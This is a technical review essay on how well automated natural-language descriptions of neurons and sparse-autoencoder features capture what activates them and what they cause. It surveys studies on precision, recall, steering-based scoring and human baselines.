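*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) applied the strong reading to GPT-4's descriptions of GPT-2 XL neurons. It tested only the best descriptions, a random 300 of the roughly 1,700 with a simulation score of at least 0.8.

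In one study, researchers treated the meaning of a description as a set of strings. "Years between 2000 and 2003" covers "2000" and "2001", but also "the year before 2002" and infinitely many other phrases, so any test has to use a sample. To measure precision, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit each description and put each one in a sentence. They checked these sentences by hand, found over 95% of them valid, and removed the wrong and ambiguous ones. To measure recall, they searched a large corpus for strings that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether each one fit the description.

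GPT-4's descriptions had an average precision of 0.64 and an average recall of 0.50. A neuron described as responding to days of the week was active in a sentence about Wednesday evening but not in one about Thursday, and it was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia. A neuron for colour words was active in a sentence about a violet and pink sky but not in one about a magenta garden. The descriptions still contained a good deal of information, since their F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) was 0.56, compared with zero when they were paired with random neurons.

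These results depend on the threshold that separates active from inactive. Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero as active. A higher threshold would probably raise recall, since GPT-4 wrote its descriptions from strong activations, but it would also lower precision.

A description can have a high simulation score and still fail this test. The group gives the example of a neuron that activates only on "2000" and has the description "year 2000 and 2001", so that its precision is 0.5. The simulation test used five top-activating texts and five random ones. If a fraction q of the corpus contains "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random texts exposes the mistake is

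1 − (1 − q)⁵ ≈ 5q.

If q is one in a thousand, the description would get a perfect score about 99.5% of the time. Among the 300 neurons, the correlation between simulation score and F1 was −0.1. But all 300 had simulation scores between 0.8 and 1, and a correlation over such a narrow range is likely to be weak.

The group also tested whether several neurons with similar descriptions could together detect the concept. They trained linear probes on neurons chosen by description and on neurons chosen at random. With one neuron, the F1 score was 0.60 when it was chosen by description and 0.29 when it was chosen at random. With 16 neurons, the scores were 0.73 and 0.69, so using descriptions to choose the neurons helped very little.

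A second set of experiments tested whether the neurons carry the described concept in the model's computation. Given "The year after 2023 is", the model answers 2024. If a neuron carries the year, giving it the activation it has on "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. Similar tests covered numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations, which make up 27% of GPT-4's descriptions. The tasks included converting miles to kilometres, choosing a verb's tense and naming a country's capital.

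For each task, the researchers replaced the activations of the top K% of neurons in a ranking, with K from 1 to 100. Neurons ranked by GPT-4's descriptions had about as much causal effect as random neurons, except on numbers, where they had somewhat more. Neurons ranked by how closely their activations followed the relevant tokens had far more effect throughout. In the first layer, the top 20% of that ranking produced 80% of the causal effect. This ranking had the advantage of using the test inputs themselves, but it shows that relevant neurons existed and that the descriptions did not identify them. The researchers found no task in which changing a single neuron was enough to change the model's behaviour, though Arora and colleagues later found such a neuron in Llama by steering.

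These results cover one explainer from 2023 and neurons of a model from 2019. They don't give an error rate for current descriptions, but the test applies to any description.

### When activity is rare

Huang and colleagues measured precision directly, by writing texts that fit the description and counting how many activated the neuron. Detection tests start from texts already known to be active or inactive. They estimate t, the share of active inputs that the judge accepts, and f, the share of inactive inputs that it wrongly accepts. Precision then also depends on π, the share of all inputs on which the component is active:

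precision = πt / [πt + (1 − π)f].

Suppose a feature is active on one token in 1,000, and a judge with the description catches 90% of those tokens with a false-alarm rate of 1%. In a million tokens, the counts are:

| | Predicted active | Predicted inactive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Inactive | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |

Balanced accuracy is (90% + 99%)/2 = 94.5%, which looks excellent. But precision is 900/10,890, or about 8%, so more than nine out of ten tokens that seem to fit the description don't activate the feature.

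For precision to reach 50%, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.09%. A test with 100 inactive examples can't measure a rate that low, because even a judge with a true rate of 1% would make no false alarms in 37% of such tests. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1% would require about 3,000 inactive examples with no false alarms.

The problem is less severe for whole texts, since a text counts as active if any of its tokens is. If activity were spread at random, about 10% of 100-token texts would contain an active token, and the same two rates would give a precision of about 90%. But detection judges make many more mistakes than those rates assume. Paulo and colleagues found a median detection score of 0.74 for Gemma features, which would mean a precision of about 23% if error rates were equal on active and inactive texts.

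How much this matters depends on how the description is used. A precision of 8% is poor for finding the feature's activations by searching for tokens that fit its description. But a token that fits is about 80 times as likely to activate the feature as a random one, so the description reflects a real pattern in the feature's activity.

### What the strongest activations leave out

Most explainers see only the texts that activate a component most, which lowers recall. Suppose a feature is active on 10,000 tokens of a corpus. Its activation is about 8 on 500 mentions of Paris and about 2 on 9,500 mentions of other European cities. The 20 strongest exemplars will all mention Paris, so a good explainer will write "the city of Paris". This description has a recall of 5%. It also misses more than 80% of the feature's total activity, because the weak activations add up to about 19,000 and the strong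 ones to only about 4,000.

A simulation test on top and random texts would probably not reveal the problem, because the top texts all mention Paris and a handful of random texts may not mention any European city.

The obvious remedy is to give the explainer examples from the whole range of activations, and Paulo and colleagues propose guidelines for writing descriptions that hold in a broader set of activating contexts. For some components, weak activations may be mostly noise that a description should ignore, but that depends on how they affect the output, which the exemplars don't show.

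In *Beyond Top Activations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on vision neurons. They took 100 random neurons from each of two image classifiers, a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, and collected one description of each neuron from each of five methods. Crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk marked which images contained the described concept. Each description's score is the correlation between these marks and the neuron's activations over the whole dataset.

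Showing people every image would have cost far too much, so the researchers sampled images that were likely to matter, either because the neuron was active or because SigLIP, an image-text model, rated the concept as likely to be present. They then reweighted the sample so that the result applied to the full dataset. For each description, three people rated each of 180 images, which cost a little over $2.

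The correlations were low, at about 0.2 for the best method. The agent MAIA scored 0.11, below CLIP-Dissect, which runs no experiments and scored 0.15. MAIA had led in earlier tests of how strongly matching images activated the neuron, which is a measure of precision. Oikarinen and colleagues attribute MAIA's low score here partly to its focus on highly activating inputs, which makes its descriptions too specific, and partly to uneven quality.

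The best method, Linear Explanations, was the only one of the five designed to fit the whole range of activations, and *Beyond Top Activations* gives this as the likely reason for its success. Its use of SigLIP may also have helped, since the researchers used SigLIP to correct the workers' mistakes too. With human ratings alone, the average for Linear Explanations fell from 0.21 to 0.11, and its lead over CLIP-Dissect, which averaged 0.10, was no longer significant. MAIA was still behind both, at 0.07.

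Even a perfect description would not reach a correlation of 1 in this test, because yes-or-no marks don't record differences in activation strength. The workers, who were not experts, also made errors. The scores therefore understate how much the descriptions capture, though probably not by enough to make 0.2 a good result. The neurons all came from late layers of image classifiers, and the researchers think language-model explainers might do better on SAE features, which top examples describe more fully.

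### Testing a feature without a description

When a text fits a description but doesn't activate the feature, either the description is too broad or the feature misses inputs it should respond to. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) separated these two problems by leaving the description out.

They collected 15 short passages that activate a feature: the ten strongest and five from the rest of the activation range. Each passage included ten tokens on either side of the active one. They gave these passages to GPT-4.1-mini, with the active tokens marked, and prompted it to write ten new ones, keeping whatever all the examples had in common and varying only what differed among them. For a feature that responds to "watermelon", a new passage might be about a watermelon-eating competition. The feature's sensitivity is the share of new passages that activate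 it.

The name comes from treating the feature as a detector of some kind of text. Huang and colleagues instead treat a description as a prediction of the feature's activity. In those terms, the same quantity is the precision of an ideal description, one exact enough to produce passages just like the real ones.

Average sensitivity was between 0.92 and 0.94 for SAEs with 65,000 features, trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, and between 0.85 and 0.87 for SAEs with a million features. In the million-feature SAEs, about one new passage in seven failed to activate the feature. Sensitivity also declined with size in tests of smaller SAEs, which covered seven types of SAE and two models.

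Features with high interpretability scores could still have low sensitivity. In one of the million-feature SAEs, 1,347 of the tested features had an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 activated on no more than half of the new passages, and 23 on no more than a fifth. Someone who read only the activating examples would find these 82 features clear, but would be wrong to conclude that the concept was absent whenever the feature didn't activate.

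To check whether GPT-4.1-mini had simply written poor imitations, the group showed human raters 62 passages that had failed to activate a feature, mixed with real activating passages and passages written for other features. The raters judged 79% of the failed passages indistinguishable from the feature's examples, compared with 83% of the real ones. Most of the failures therefore seem to come from the features rather than from poor imitation. The position of the relevant word explains a few of the failures, since features failed to activate more often when the word came near the start of the passage, with little text before it.

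One known cause is feature absorption, which researchers described in 2024. Because training rewards an SAE for using few features at once, a feature for mathematics may not activate on algebra if the dictionary has a separate feature for algebra. An accurate description would be something like "mathematics, except algebra", but an explainer given only activating texts cannot identify the exception. Larger dictionaries have more of these specialised features, which may explain why sensitivity falls as dictionary size increases.

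These averages are for fairly easy features. Tian and colleagues excluded features too rare to provide 15 examples and features that often stopped activating when the examples were cut to about 20 tokens. The second filter removed 79% of the tested features in the million-feature SAEs. In a separate set of 112 smaller SAEs, it raised average sensitivity from 0.83 to 0.98. Some of the excluded features probably depend on context further back in the text, which would make them harder to describe and to test.

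Sensitivity also doesn't indicate recall. Two thirds of the 15 examples were the ones that activated the feature most strongly, and any kind of text missing from the examples would be missing from the new passages too.

### Several descriptions for one neuron

A single phrase describing a polysemantic neuron has to be either too narrow or too vague. Suppose that 40% of a neuron's activity is on academic citations, 30% is on Korean text, 20% is on HTTP requests, and the remaining 10% follows no pattern. The description "academic citations" has a recall of 40%. A phrase that covered all three categories would have to be as broad as "structured or foreign text", which has very low precision. The natural solution is to give the neuron three descriptions, which together have a recall of 90%.

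Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *NeuronScope*, built a system of several agents to do this. It works in four steps:

1. An agent reads the neuron's top texts and writes a long first explanation that includes every plausible cue.
2. A second agent breaks this into atomic conditions, each of which makes one claim that a test could refute.
3. The system turns the conditions into vectors and clusters them by similarity, so that five ways of describing causal language become one group.
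4. For each group, another agent picks a representative description and revises it for up to five rounds, with all earlier versions and their scores in view. The score is the correlation between predicted and true activations.

The researchers tested neurons from four layers in each of three models. Averaged over the layers, the results are:

| Model | Descriptions per neuron | Score before revision | Score after revision |
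|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.9 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.4 | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2.3 | 0.47 | 0.57 |

Revision raised the score by 0.05 to 0.10 in all 12 layers. But the versions with and without revision break up and cluster the first explanation in the same way, so the table can't show that five descriptions capture more of a neuron's activity than one.

The number of descriptions also may not match the number of things a neuron responds to. The first agent has to list every plausible cue, which encourages a long list, and the clustering then groups the phrases by meaning. If a neuron responds to commas before names, the agent may mention punctuation, people and lists, which would form three groups even though the neuron has one trigger. Evidence for separate triggers would need to show that each group of texts activates the neuron when the other cues are absent.

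Liu, Miao and colleagues limit their task to the texts that activate a neuron most strongly, and aim to fit each description to its own share of those texts. A set of descriptions can do well on this task and still miss most of the neuron's weak activity. A more direct measure would be the recall and precision of the whole set on texts from the neuron's full range of activation.

Each added description can raise recall but may also lower precision. If a neuron responds to only one in ten Korean texts, for example, adding "Korean text" produces nine false predictions for every correct one.

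### Looking for counterexamples

*Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi, 2025) addresses both overly broad descriptions and descriptions that ignore polysemanticity. Its main change is to search for close negatives to use as the inactive texts, instead of drawing these at random. Close negatives are sentences that resemble the activating ones but do not activate the feature.

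The web development label shows why this helps. If 1% of ordinary texts are about web development, a judge with that label will wrongly accept about one random inactive text in 100. It will also accept the active texts, which are about a kind of web or app programming, so balanced accuracy will be over 99%. If the inactive texts are instead tutorials on JavaScript and CSS, the judge will accept nearly all of them, and balanced accuracy will fall to about 50%, which shows that the label is too broad.

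Ma and colleagues also replace the single phrase with a structured description that has several parts, and they search for it through a tree of revisions instead of a single sequence. They report that both changes improve the descriptions and that the close negatives expose biases in existing methods.

Close negatives are deliberately unrepresentative, so the false-alarm rate on them can't go into the precision formula. A judge that gives false alarms on half of them might do so on only one ordinary text in 1,000. Close negatives are useful for comparing two descriptions and for showing an explainer what to fix. Estimating precision in ordinary text would take either a very large random sample or reweighting like that of Oikarinen and colleagues.

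Labels for complex behaviour may need this kind of test most. Researchers often look for a "reasoning" feature by comparing activations on step-by-step solutions with activations on other text, but the solutions also share phrases such as "let us" and "therefore". *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models* (2026) argues that sparsity can make a feature concentrate on these phrases. Representing all the forms reasoning can take would require many more directions than representing a recurring phrase, so a sparse SAE may capture only the phrase. Close negatives for such a feature would be texts that use "therefore" without any reasoning. Testing whether the feature responds to reasoning in unusual words would be just as useful.

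### Is the description wrong, or is there no short description?

Some failures come from the descriptions. In early trials, Tian and colleagues added automated descriptions to the prompt that already contained the examples, and the new passages became less likely to activate the feature. After reading samples, they concluded that the descriptions were sometimes too general and imprecise. For these features, the examples contained a more exact pattern than the explainer had described.

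The wording of a description can also be ambiguous. Huang and colleagues point to descriptions such as "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which may or may not include question marks. More than 30% of GPT-4's descriptions contain the phrase "related to". It is unclear whether "pizza and related food items" covers mozzarella or lasagne, and therefore which texts should count against the description. Huang and colleagues suggest that a formal language, such as a programming language, might be better for writing descriptions.

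*Semantic Regexes* (2025) tries something close to this, with a restricted language for describing features. Its descriptions were about as accurate as ordinary ones on automated tests, and they were shorter and more consistent across features that behave alike. Descriptions therefore don't seem to need vagueness to be accurate. Removing it didn't raise accuracy either, which suggests that vagueness isn't the main reason for low scores, at least when the judge is a language model that picks one reading of a vague phrase.

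Other failures come from the component itself. If a mathematics feature doesn't respond to algebra, rewording its description won't change that. Most of the features that Meng and colleagues inspected by hand had no coherent pattern in their top texts for an explainer to describe. The problem is more general for neurons. Bills and colleagues got much higher simulation scores for combinations of neurons than for single ones, although part of that gain was circular.

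Longer descriptions help with some components. In the vision study, most methods had higher automated scores when they could combine several concepts. The best method reached a correlation of 0.38 on ResNet-50 with an average of 4.7 concepts per neuron, and 0.35 on the vision transformer with 1.8. These scores leave most of the variation in activity unexplained, probably in part because SigLIP makes errors in recognising the concepts.

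If length is unlimited, every component has a perfect description, because the description can list every input that activates the component. To claim that a component has no short description, a study would have to show how accuracy grows with length, and few do. A restricted language makes this easier because its descriptions consist of standard parts at different levels of abstraction. *Semantic Regexes* uses these parts as a rough measure of a feature's complexity, which it compares across a model.

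## Does a description say what a component causes?

Gur-Arieh and colleagues show a feature that activates on sentences about business rivalry, such as one about a bidding war and one about how Amazon might win a contest. When active, it makes the word "war" more likely, in English and in other languages. An explainer given only the activating texts described the feature as relating to bidding and offers in a competitive context. Anyone who used that description to steer the model would expect more text about auctions but get more about war. An explainer given only the promoted words wrote "war", which would lead a reader to expect the feature to activate on text about military history. With both facts, the reader can guess that the feature helps the model write phrases like "bidding war", "trade war" and "culture war".

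What activates a component can differ from what the component causes. This isn't surprising in a network that learned to predict the next token, because a component can be useful by recognising one thing and promoting whatever tends to follow it.

### Three sources of evidence

Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared three methods of describing a component, all with GPT-4o mini as the explainer. The usual method, which they call MaxAct, gives the explainer the texts that activate the component most strongly.

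VocabProj gives it a list of tokens and needs no text. Like the logit lens, it applies the model's final output step, in this case to the feature's decoder direction d:

token scores = W × LayerNorm(d),

where W is the unembedding matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary, and LayerNorm is the model's own final rescaling step. A high score for "war" means that d points in a direction that raises the logit of "war". The explainer receives the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring tokens and writes a phrase. The calculation treats d as if it went straight to the output, so it ignores whatever the layers in between do with it.

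TokenChange includes those layers because it measures the feature's effect by running the model, rather than predicting it from the weights as VocabProj does. The researchers run the model on 32 random passages of 32 tokens each, once normally and once with the feature fixed at a high value. They rank tokens by the average change in their logits over all positions and give the explainer the 20 tokens at each end of the ranking.

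The group estimates that describing every MLP feature of Gemma-2 2B takes about 140 times less computation with VocabProj than with MaxAct, and about 400 times less with TokenChange. The saving for TokenChange looks greatly overstated. In this estimate, MaxAct processes 3.2 million tokens once and collects exemplars for all features in the same pass. TokenChange needs a separate steered run of 1,024 tokens for each feature, so beyond about 3,000 features it should take more computation than MaxAct. TokenChange is therefore efficient only when there are few features to describe, while VocabProj is efficient even for a whole dictionary.

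### Testing descriptions against steered text

The researchers scored each description twice. One score came from the input-based test, in which five sentences written to match the description must activate the component more than five unrelated ones. Transluce's neuron descriptions passed this test 89.8% of the time. The test is harder for SAE features than for neurons because a sparse feature may stay at zero on all ten sentences, and a tie counts as a failure. A score of 20% is therefore not worse than guessing.

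In the output-based test, the subject model continues three short openings, such as "I think", while the researchers hold the feature at a fixed value. They use four values per opening, two positive and two negative, which gives 12 texts. They choose the values so that steering changes the model's next-token probabilities by the same two amounts for every feature, measured by KL divergence (a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ). They then produce two more sets of 12 texts, each by steering a random feature. A judge model reads the description and all three sets, then picks the set that matches the description. Guessing would be right a third of the time.

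Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran both tests on thousands of features and neurons. Each cell below gives the percentage of descriptions that passed the input-based test, then the percentage that passed the output-based test:

| Evidence given to the explainer | Gemma-2 2B, residual-stream SAEs | Gemma-2 2B, MLP SAEs | Llama-3.1 8B, residual-stream SAE | Llama-3.1 8B Instruct, neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
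| MaxAct | 56.6 / 49.2 | 50.4 / 35.1 | 30.3 / 71.8 | 85.6 / 36.9 |
| Transluce's best of 25 | – | – | – | 89.8 / 39.0 |
| VocabProj | 50.1 / 56.5 | 20.9 / 37.2 | 18.2 / 64.2 | 71.2 / 45.8 |
| TokenChange | 44.7 / 54.9 | 22.3 / 40.3 | 21.4 / 72.0 | 74.0 / 43.8 |
| All three, in one prompt | 66.6 / 64.9 | 55.7 / 48.7 | 36.0 / 71.2 | 86.2 / 41.8 |
| All three descriptions, joined | 57.7 / 66.9 | 31.6 / 49.9 | 28.5 / 75.4 | 84.9 / 44.6 |

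MaxAct scored highest on the input-based test for every type of component, sometimes by 30 points or more. Results on the output-based test were more mixed, although the paper states that TokenChange and VocabProj won it just as consistently. Those two methods beat MaxAct by up to nine points on Gemma's features and Llama's neurons. On Llama's residual-stream features, MaxAct was level with TokenChange and well ahead of VocabProj. On GPT-2 small's residual-stream features, all three were within about a point of each other.

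The Transluce result is the clearest sign that the input and output tests measure different things. Transluce's descriptions, selected by simulation score, beat MaxAct's by four points on inputs but by only two on outputs, a difference within the margin of error. Selecting descriptions for how well they predict activations hardly helped anyone recognise what the neurons do to the output.

Combining the evidence worked better than any single method, except on the output score for neurons, where VocabProj alone did at least as well as any combination. For Gemma's residual-stream features, one prompt containing all three kinds of evidence scored ten points higher than the best single method on inputs and eight points higher on outputs. Concatenating the three descriptions instead raised the output score further but lost much of the gain on inputs. Having a language model summarise the three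 descriptions did worse than either of these approaches.

VocabProj's output scores are poor in early layers and improve towards the end of the model, as expected, since the method skips the layers after the one it describes. Features of MLP layers scored far lower than residual-stream features. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that each MLP layer changes the residual stream only gradually, which would make its features harder to steer.

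An automatic judge could be unreliable here, so six graduate students also rated descriptions of 100 Gemma features. They agreed that MaxAct was better on inputs, VocabProj on outputs and the combined prompt on both, although VocabProj's lead on outputs was smaller in their ratings than in the judge's. People also find it difficult to notice that one theme appears slightly more often than usual across a dozen odd texts.

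### How often the two descriptions differ

The researchers compared the MaxAct and VocabProj descriptions of another 100 Gemma features by hand. In 41 cases the two were similar. In 23, the VocabProj description was a more general version of the MaxAct one. In another 23, the two covered different aspects of the feature that made sense together. For example, one feature activates on references to political events and promotes words for days, weeks and months. In the remaining 13, the researchers saw no clear relation.

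The sample included only descriptions that passed both tests. A MaxAct description is more likely to pass the output-based test if the feature promotes the same kind of word that activates it, so the true share of similar pairs is probably below 41%.

Evidence about a feature's outputs can also suggest inputs that might activate it. In some Gemma SAEs, up to 29% of features are "dead", meaning they never activated on the texts Neuronpedia used. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 of these and built about 1,600 prompts for each from the VocabProj and TokenChange results. The prompts activated 62% of the dead residual-stream features but only 9% of the MLP ones. Most of the successes came from the shortest prompt, a start-of-text marker followed by one listed token. Testing the same number of random tokens would show how much of this success came from the lists rather than from trying so many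 unusual prompts.

### Intervention scoring

One Gemma 2 9B feature looks nearly uninterpretable from its inputs, and its description has a detection score of 0.6, not far above guessing. But when Paulo and colleagues raised the feature's activation, the model produced words connected with reputation. The feature is active wherever such a word is likely to come next, and those contexts have little else in common. An explainer can describe the feature's effect by recognizing these words, but to describe the contexts it would have to work out how the model predicts that reputation is about to come up.

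Intervention scoring rewards a description of how a feature affects the model's output. The researchers collect 40 passages that activate the feature, spread across its activation range, and cut each one off at the first token where the feature becomes active. They raise the feature's activation on ten of these passages and list the tokens whose probability increases most. The explainer, Llama 3.1 8B, writes a short phrase from these lists. If the tokens "4", "10" and "one" became more likely, the phrase might be "numbers".

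They use the other 30 passages for scoring. The subject model continues each one by up to eight tokens, once normally and once with the feature raised. A second model then reads the result, followed by the words "The above passage contains an amplified amount of", and the researchers record how much probability it gives to the description. The score is the average of

log p(description | steered text) − log p(description | normal text).

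Suppose the scoring model gives "reputation" a probability of 0.1% after the normal text and 0.8% after the steered text. The difference in log probability is log 8, or about 2.1. The test therefore measures how much easier the description is to guess from the steered text than from the normal text. It doesn't require anyone to predict the steered text from the description.

Strong steering would inflate the score, because a model that writes "reputation" eight times in a row is easy to describe. Paulo and colleagues therefore adjust the strength for each feature until the KL divergence is within about 10% of a fixed target, and compare only features steered by the same amount.

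At layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B, intervention scores were higher than for features of a randomly initialised SAE or when the researchers shuffled the descriptions between features. They also had a slight negative correlation with fuzzing scores. Intervention scoring can show that a feature with a low fuzzing score is interpretable if the feature has a recognisable effect on the next few words. Most such features are likely to be in later layers, because intervention scores rise with depth on average and are small for nearly all early features. An early feature with a low intervention score may still have an effect through many later components, without producing a single theme in eight tokens of text.

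The comparison gives each feature an input description, written from texts that activate it, and an output description, written from tokens it promotes. Some features with poor input descriptions have good output descriptions. Their input descriptions are still poor, though, and input descriptions are the kind most databases contain. A forum post, *Automating interpretability with agents*, similarly observes that Delphi's usual pipeline can't identify features of this kind because it doesn't use the tokens a feature promotes.

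### Reading a feature's role from its connections

All of these methods still need a language model to write the phrase. Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, object that this replaces one black box with another. If nobody understands the explainer, its account of the subject model may be unfaithful for reasons nobody can inspect. The account will also depend on the prompt and the choice of texts.

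Their alternative uses transcoders, whose features imitate an MLP layer. The influence of an earlier feature j on a later feature k at the same token is roughly

(activation of j) × (d · e),

where d is the decoder direction of j and e is the encoder vector of k, the weights with which k reads the residual stream. Only the first factor depends on the text. The second is a fixed connection strength that researchers can read from the weights.

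WeightLens, the first of the group's two methods, looks for unusually strong connections. It compares a feature's encoder vector with the model's embedding of every token and keeps the extreme outliers as candidate triggers. It also finds the earlier features most strongly connected to this one and adds their tokens to the list. Since a strong weight may have no effect in practice, WeightLens then runs the model on each candidate and keeps only the tokens that activate the feature. It also merges forms of the same word, such as "apologise" and "apologised". The result is a list of words, to which the researchers can add the tokens that the feature promotes.

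WeightLens found validated tokens for 58.8% of the features of GPT-2 small, 32.7% for Gemma-2-2B and 25.4% for Llama-3.2-1B. On about 250 Gemma features per layer, its descriptions were at least as good as activation-based ones for generating texts that activate the feature. They did worse on purity, which measures whether the feature is active mainly on matching texts. A feature may respond to "bank" on its own and also to many phrases that no list of single words would include. Having GPT-4o-mini turn the lists into phrases made little difference to the scores.

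The remaining features depend on context. The group's second method, CircuitLens, traces which earlier tokens contributed to each of their activations through the attention heads, and which of the next 15 generated tokens the feature influenced. It hides the rest of the text, groups examples with similar contributors, and has an explainer describe each group. For example, one layer-21 feature of Gemma is active on the word "on" and on certain verbs. Hiding the irrelevant words makes it easier to see that, after "shall be conducted on", the feature helps the model continue with "the basis of". A description of the active tokens alone would have been "the preposition 'on'", which is accurate but almost useless.

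CircuitLens uses an explainer again, but leaves less for it to work out. A language model also graded the descriptions from both methods, so the objection applies to the group's own evaluation as well as to everyone else's. The objection seems to me most serious when no direct measurement supports the grade, because a description that predicts measured activations on new texts is useful however it was produced.

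Every method, including the standard ones, scored low for the effect on the output, though scores rose somewhat in later layers. Golimblevskaia and colleagues attribute the low scores to redundancy, since a transcoder feature adds a small amount to the residual stream and other components may have much the same effect. Steering one feature alone therefore changes little, so they suggest steering groups of features or whole circuits instead.

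### Checking the weights by removing the feature

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, apply similar projections to ordinary SAEs, treating each feature as a pair of vectors. They compare the encoder vector with the token embeddings to predict which input tokens switch the feature on, and the decoder direction with the unembedding matrix to predict which output tokens it promotes. They test the predicted effects by removing features.

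The researchers call a feature semantic if its top tokens form a coherent group. The ten highest-scoring tokens must have similar spellings and similar embeddings, and a few tokens must stand out from the rest. For example, one Gemma-2-9B feature that qualifies has "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice" and "chilled" among its top tokens. By this standard, about a quarter of the features in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B promote a coherent set of output tokens, with higher shares in the first and last layers than in the middle. The exact share means little because the researchers set each cut-off at the median of one chosen layer, but the pattern across layers hardly changed when they moved the cut-offs. They also had Llama-3-70B-Instruct judge samples of features without seeing the labels, and its judgments mostly agreed with the criterion.

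In Llama-3.1-8B, almost no early features promote a coherent set of output tokens, but the share rises to over 50% in the last layer. Features that recognise a coherent set of input tokens nearly disappear after the first third of the model. Liu and Deng think Llama differs from Gemma because Gemma uses the same matrix to read tokens in and to score them at the end, while Llama uses two. The comparison covers only two Gemma models and one Llama model, so other differences between the families could also be responsible. In Llama, at least, a method that looks only at promoted tokens will find little in the early layers.

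To check the predicted effects, they took 100 semantic features per layer, ran the model on the text that activates each one most, and set the feature to zero. They measured how much this changed the logit of the token that the feature should promote most. As a control, they removed a non-semantic feature from the same layer that was active at the same position and had a matching norm. The semantic feature had the larger effect in 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer and model. Its median effect was between 0.8 and 7.1 logits, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for the control.

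These effects are large, and no language model had to interpret them. In the last layers, the result is almost guaranteed mathematically, because removing a vector that points towards "freezer" just before the output will lower the logit of "freezer". The result is more informative in earlier layers, where later components could have cancelled the change. The test was also limited to the features that the criterion had selected, and to each feature's strongest activation.

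Many of the other features may have effects that no list of tokens can show. For instance, a feature that marks a name as already mentioned could reduce later heads' attention to that name without directly promoting any word. Liu and Deng also project each decoder direction onto the queries and keys of the next layer's attention heads, which determine how much each position attends to the others. They report that this participation in attention peaks in the middle layers, where coherent tokens are rarest in Gemma.

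### What an edit would require

Suppose a developer wants a model to stop calling every business dispute a war. The obvious edit is to set the "war" feature to zero. The developer would not find this feature in a database that listed only its input description, "bidding and offers". The output description would help them find it, but that description comes from turning the feature up on passages unrelated to business. It doesn't establish that turning the feature off will remove the word from a sentence about a takeover. If two other features also promote "war" there, the sentence may not change.

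The developer would also need to know what else the edit changes. The feature may help with texts about real wars, and it may have a second effect that no description mentions. Neither output score penalises a description for leaving out such an effect. The description "war" could get a perfect score for a feature that promoted "war" and also made the grammar worse. In the test by Gur-Arieh and colleagues, a description can pass without indicating the direction of the effect, because each set mixes texts from positive and negative steering and the researchers did not distinguish promotion from suppression.

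When the group strengthened the edit by doubling its steering targets for 800 Gemma features, the scores stayed similar but the text became more degenerate. A description can therefore still be correct when the edit is strong enough to make the model unusable.

Current descriptions only partly capture what a component causes. The best output score for Gemma's residual-stream features, 66.9%, is what we would expect if the judge recognised the effect of half the features and guessed the rest. For Llama's neurons, the best score of 45.8% corresponds to recognising about one in five, and the score for Transluce's published descriptions corresponds to fewer than one in ten. This fits Huang and colleagues' earlier finding that neurons chosen using GPT-4's descriptions mostly had no more causal effect than random ones. Editing the "war" feature also requires its description to be right about both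 what activates it and what it causes. On Gemma, descriptions from the combined prompt passed the two tests 66.6% and 64.9% of the time, so anywhere from 32% to 65% of them could have passed both.

A description that covers a component's output is still a good way to find candidates for editing. The developer could use VocabProj to list the features that promote "war", then set them to zero, separately and together, on business texts, military history and unrelated writing. The change in the probability of "war" would show whether the edit works, and changes in the model's other predictions would show its side effects. Agents that explain circuits already run such experiments on a few components. The large databases of descriptions don't include these measurements, so for now anyone who wants to edit a model has to make them.

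## Are the automated descriptions as good as a human expert's?

When Transluce released its neuron descriptions in 2024, it claimed that they were about as good as a human expert's on automated metrics. In 2026, Parkhamchuk and Payne, working in the SPAR mentoring programme, reported that human experts had scored well below two automated systems. How much these results mean depends on who the humans were, what they had to work with, and who judged the descriptions. The main comparisons are:

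| Study or system | Components | Human writers | Judge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bills and colleagues | Neurons of GPT-2 XL | Paid contractors | GPT-4 as simulator | Humans ahead |
| EleutherAI | 35 SAE features of GPT-2 | One of the researchers | Llama 3 70B, on detection and fuzzing | About level |
| SASC | Features of BERT, an older language model | Human labellers | Activation on texts written to match | Machine ahead |
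| MAIA | Artificial vision neurons | People with the agent's prompt and tools | People | Machine slightly ahead |
| Choi and colleagues | 100 neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | One author, 3.6 minutes per neuron | Two simulators | Machine ahead |
| Parkhamchuk and Payne | 27 SAE features of Gemma 2 2B | Interpretability researchers with test prompts and steering | Claude Haiku 4.5 and an embedding score | Machine far ahead |

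Of the comparisons since 2023, only MAIA's had people as judges, and its neurons were artificial ones with a known answer.

### The early baselines

In 2023, Bills and colleagues found that even GPT-4 wrote worse explanations than people did. According to their credits, paid contractors wrote the human explanations, after two of the researchers had produced an earlier baseline. GPT-4 was also the simulator used to score the explanations. Any resulting bias should have favoured GPT-4's own phrasing, so it probably didn't create the humans' lead. But the vast majority of GPT-4's explanations scored poorly, so a writer could beat them and still describe most neurons badly.

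A year later, EleutherAI found that language models and humans wrote similar explanations of SAE features. One of the researchers described 35 features of GPT-2, and the models described 350. A sample of 35 is too small to show a slight difference. Among the Gemma features that Paulo and colleagues scored later, the middle half of detection scores ran from 0.63 to 0.85. If the GPT-2 features varied as much, an average over 35 of them would be uncertain by about 0.05 in either direction. EleutherAI also warned that people don't always write descriptions with fuzzing and detection scores in mind, and that measuring what people consider a good description may require a different score.

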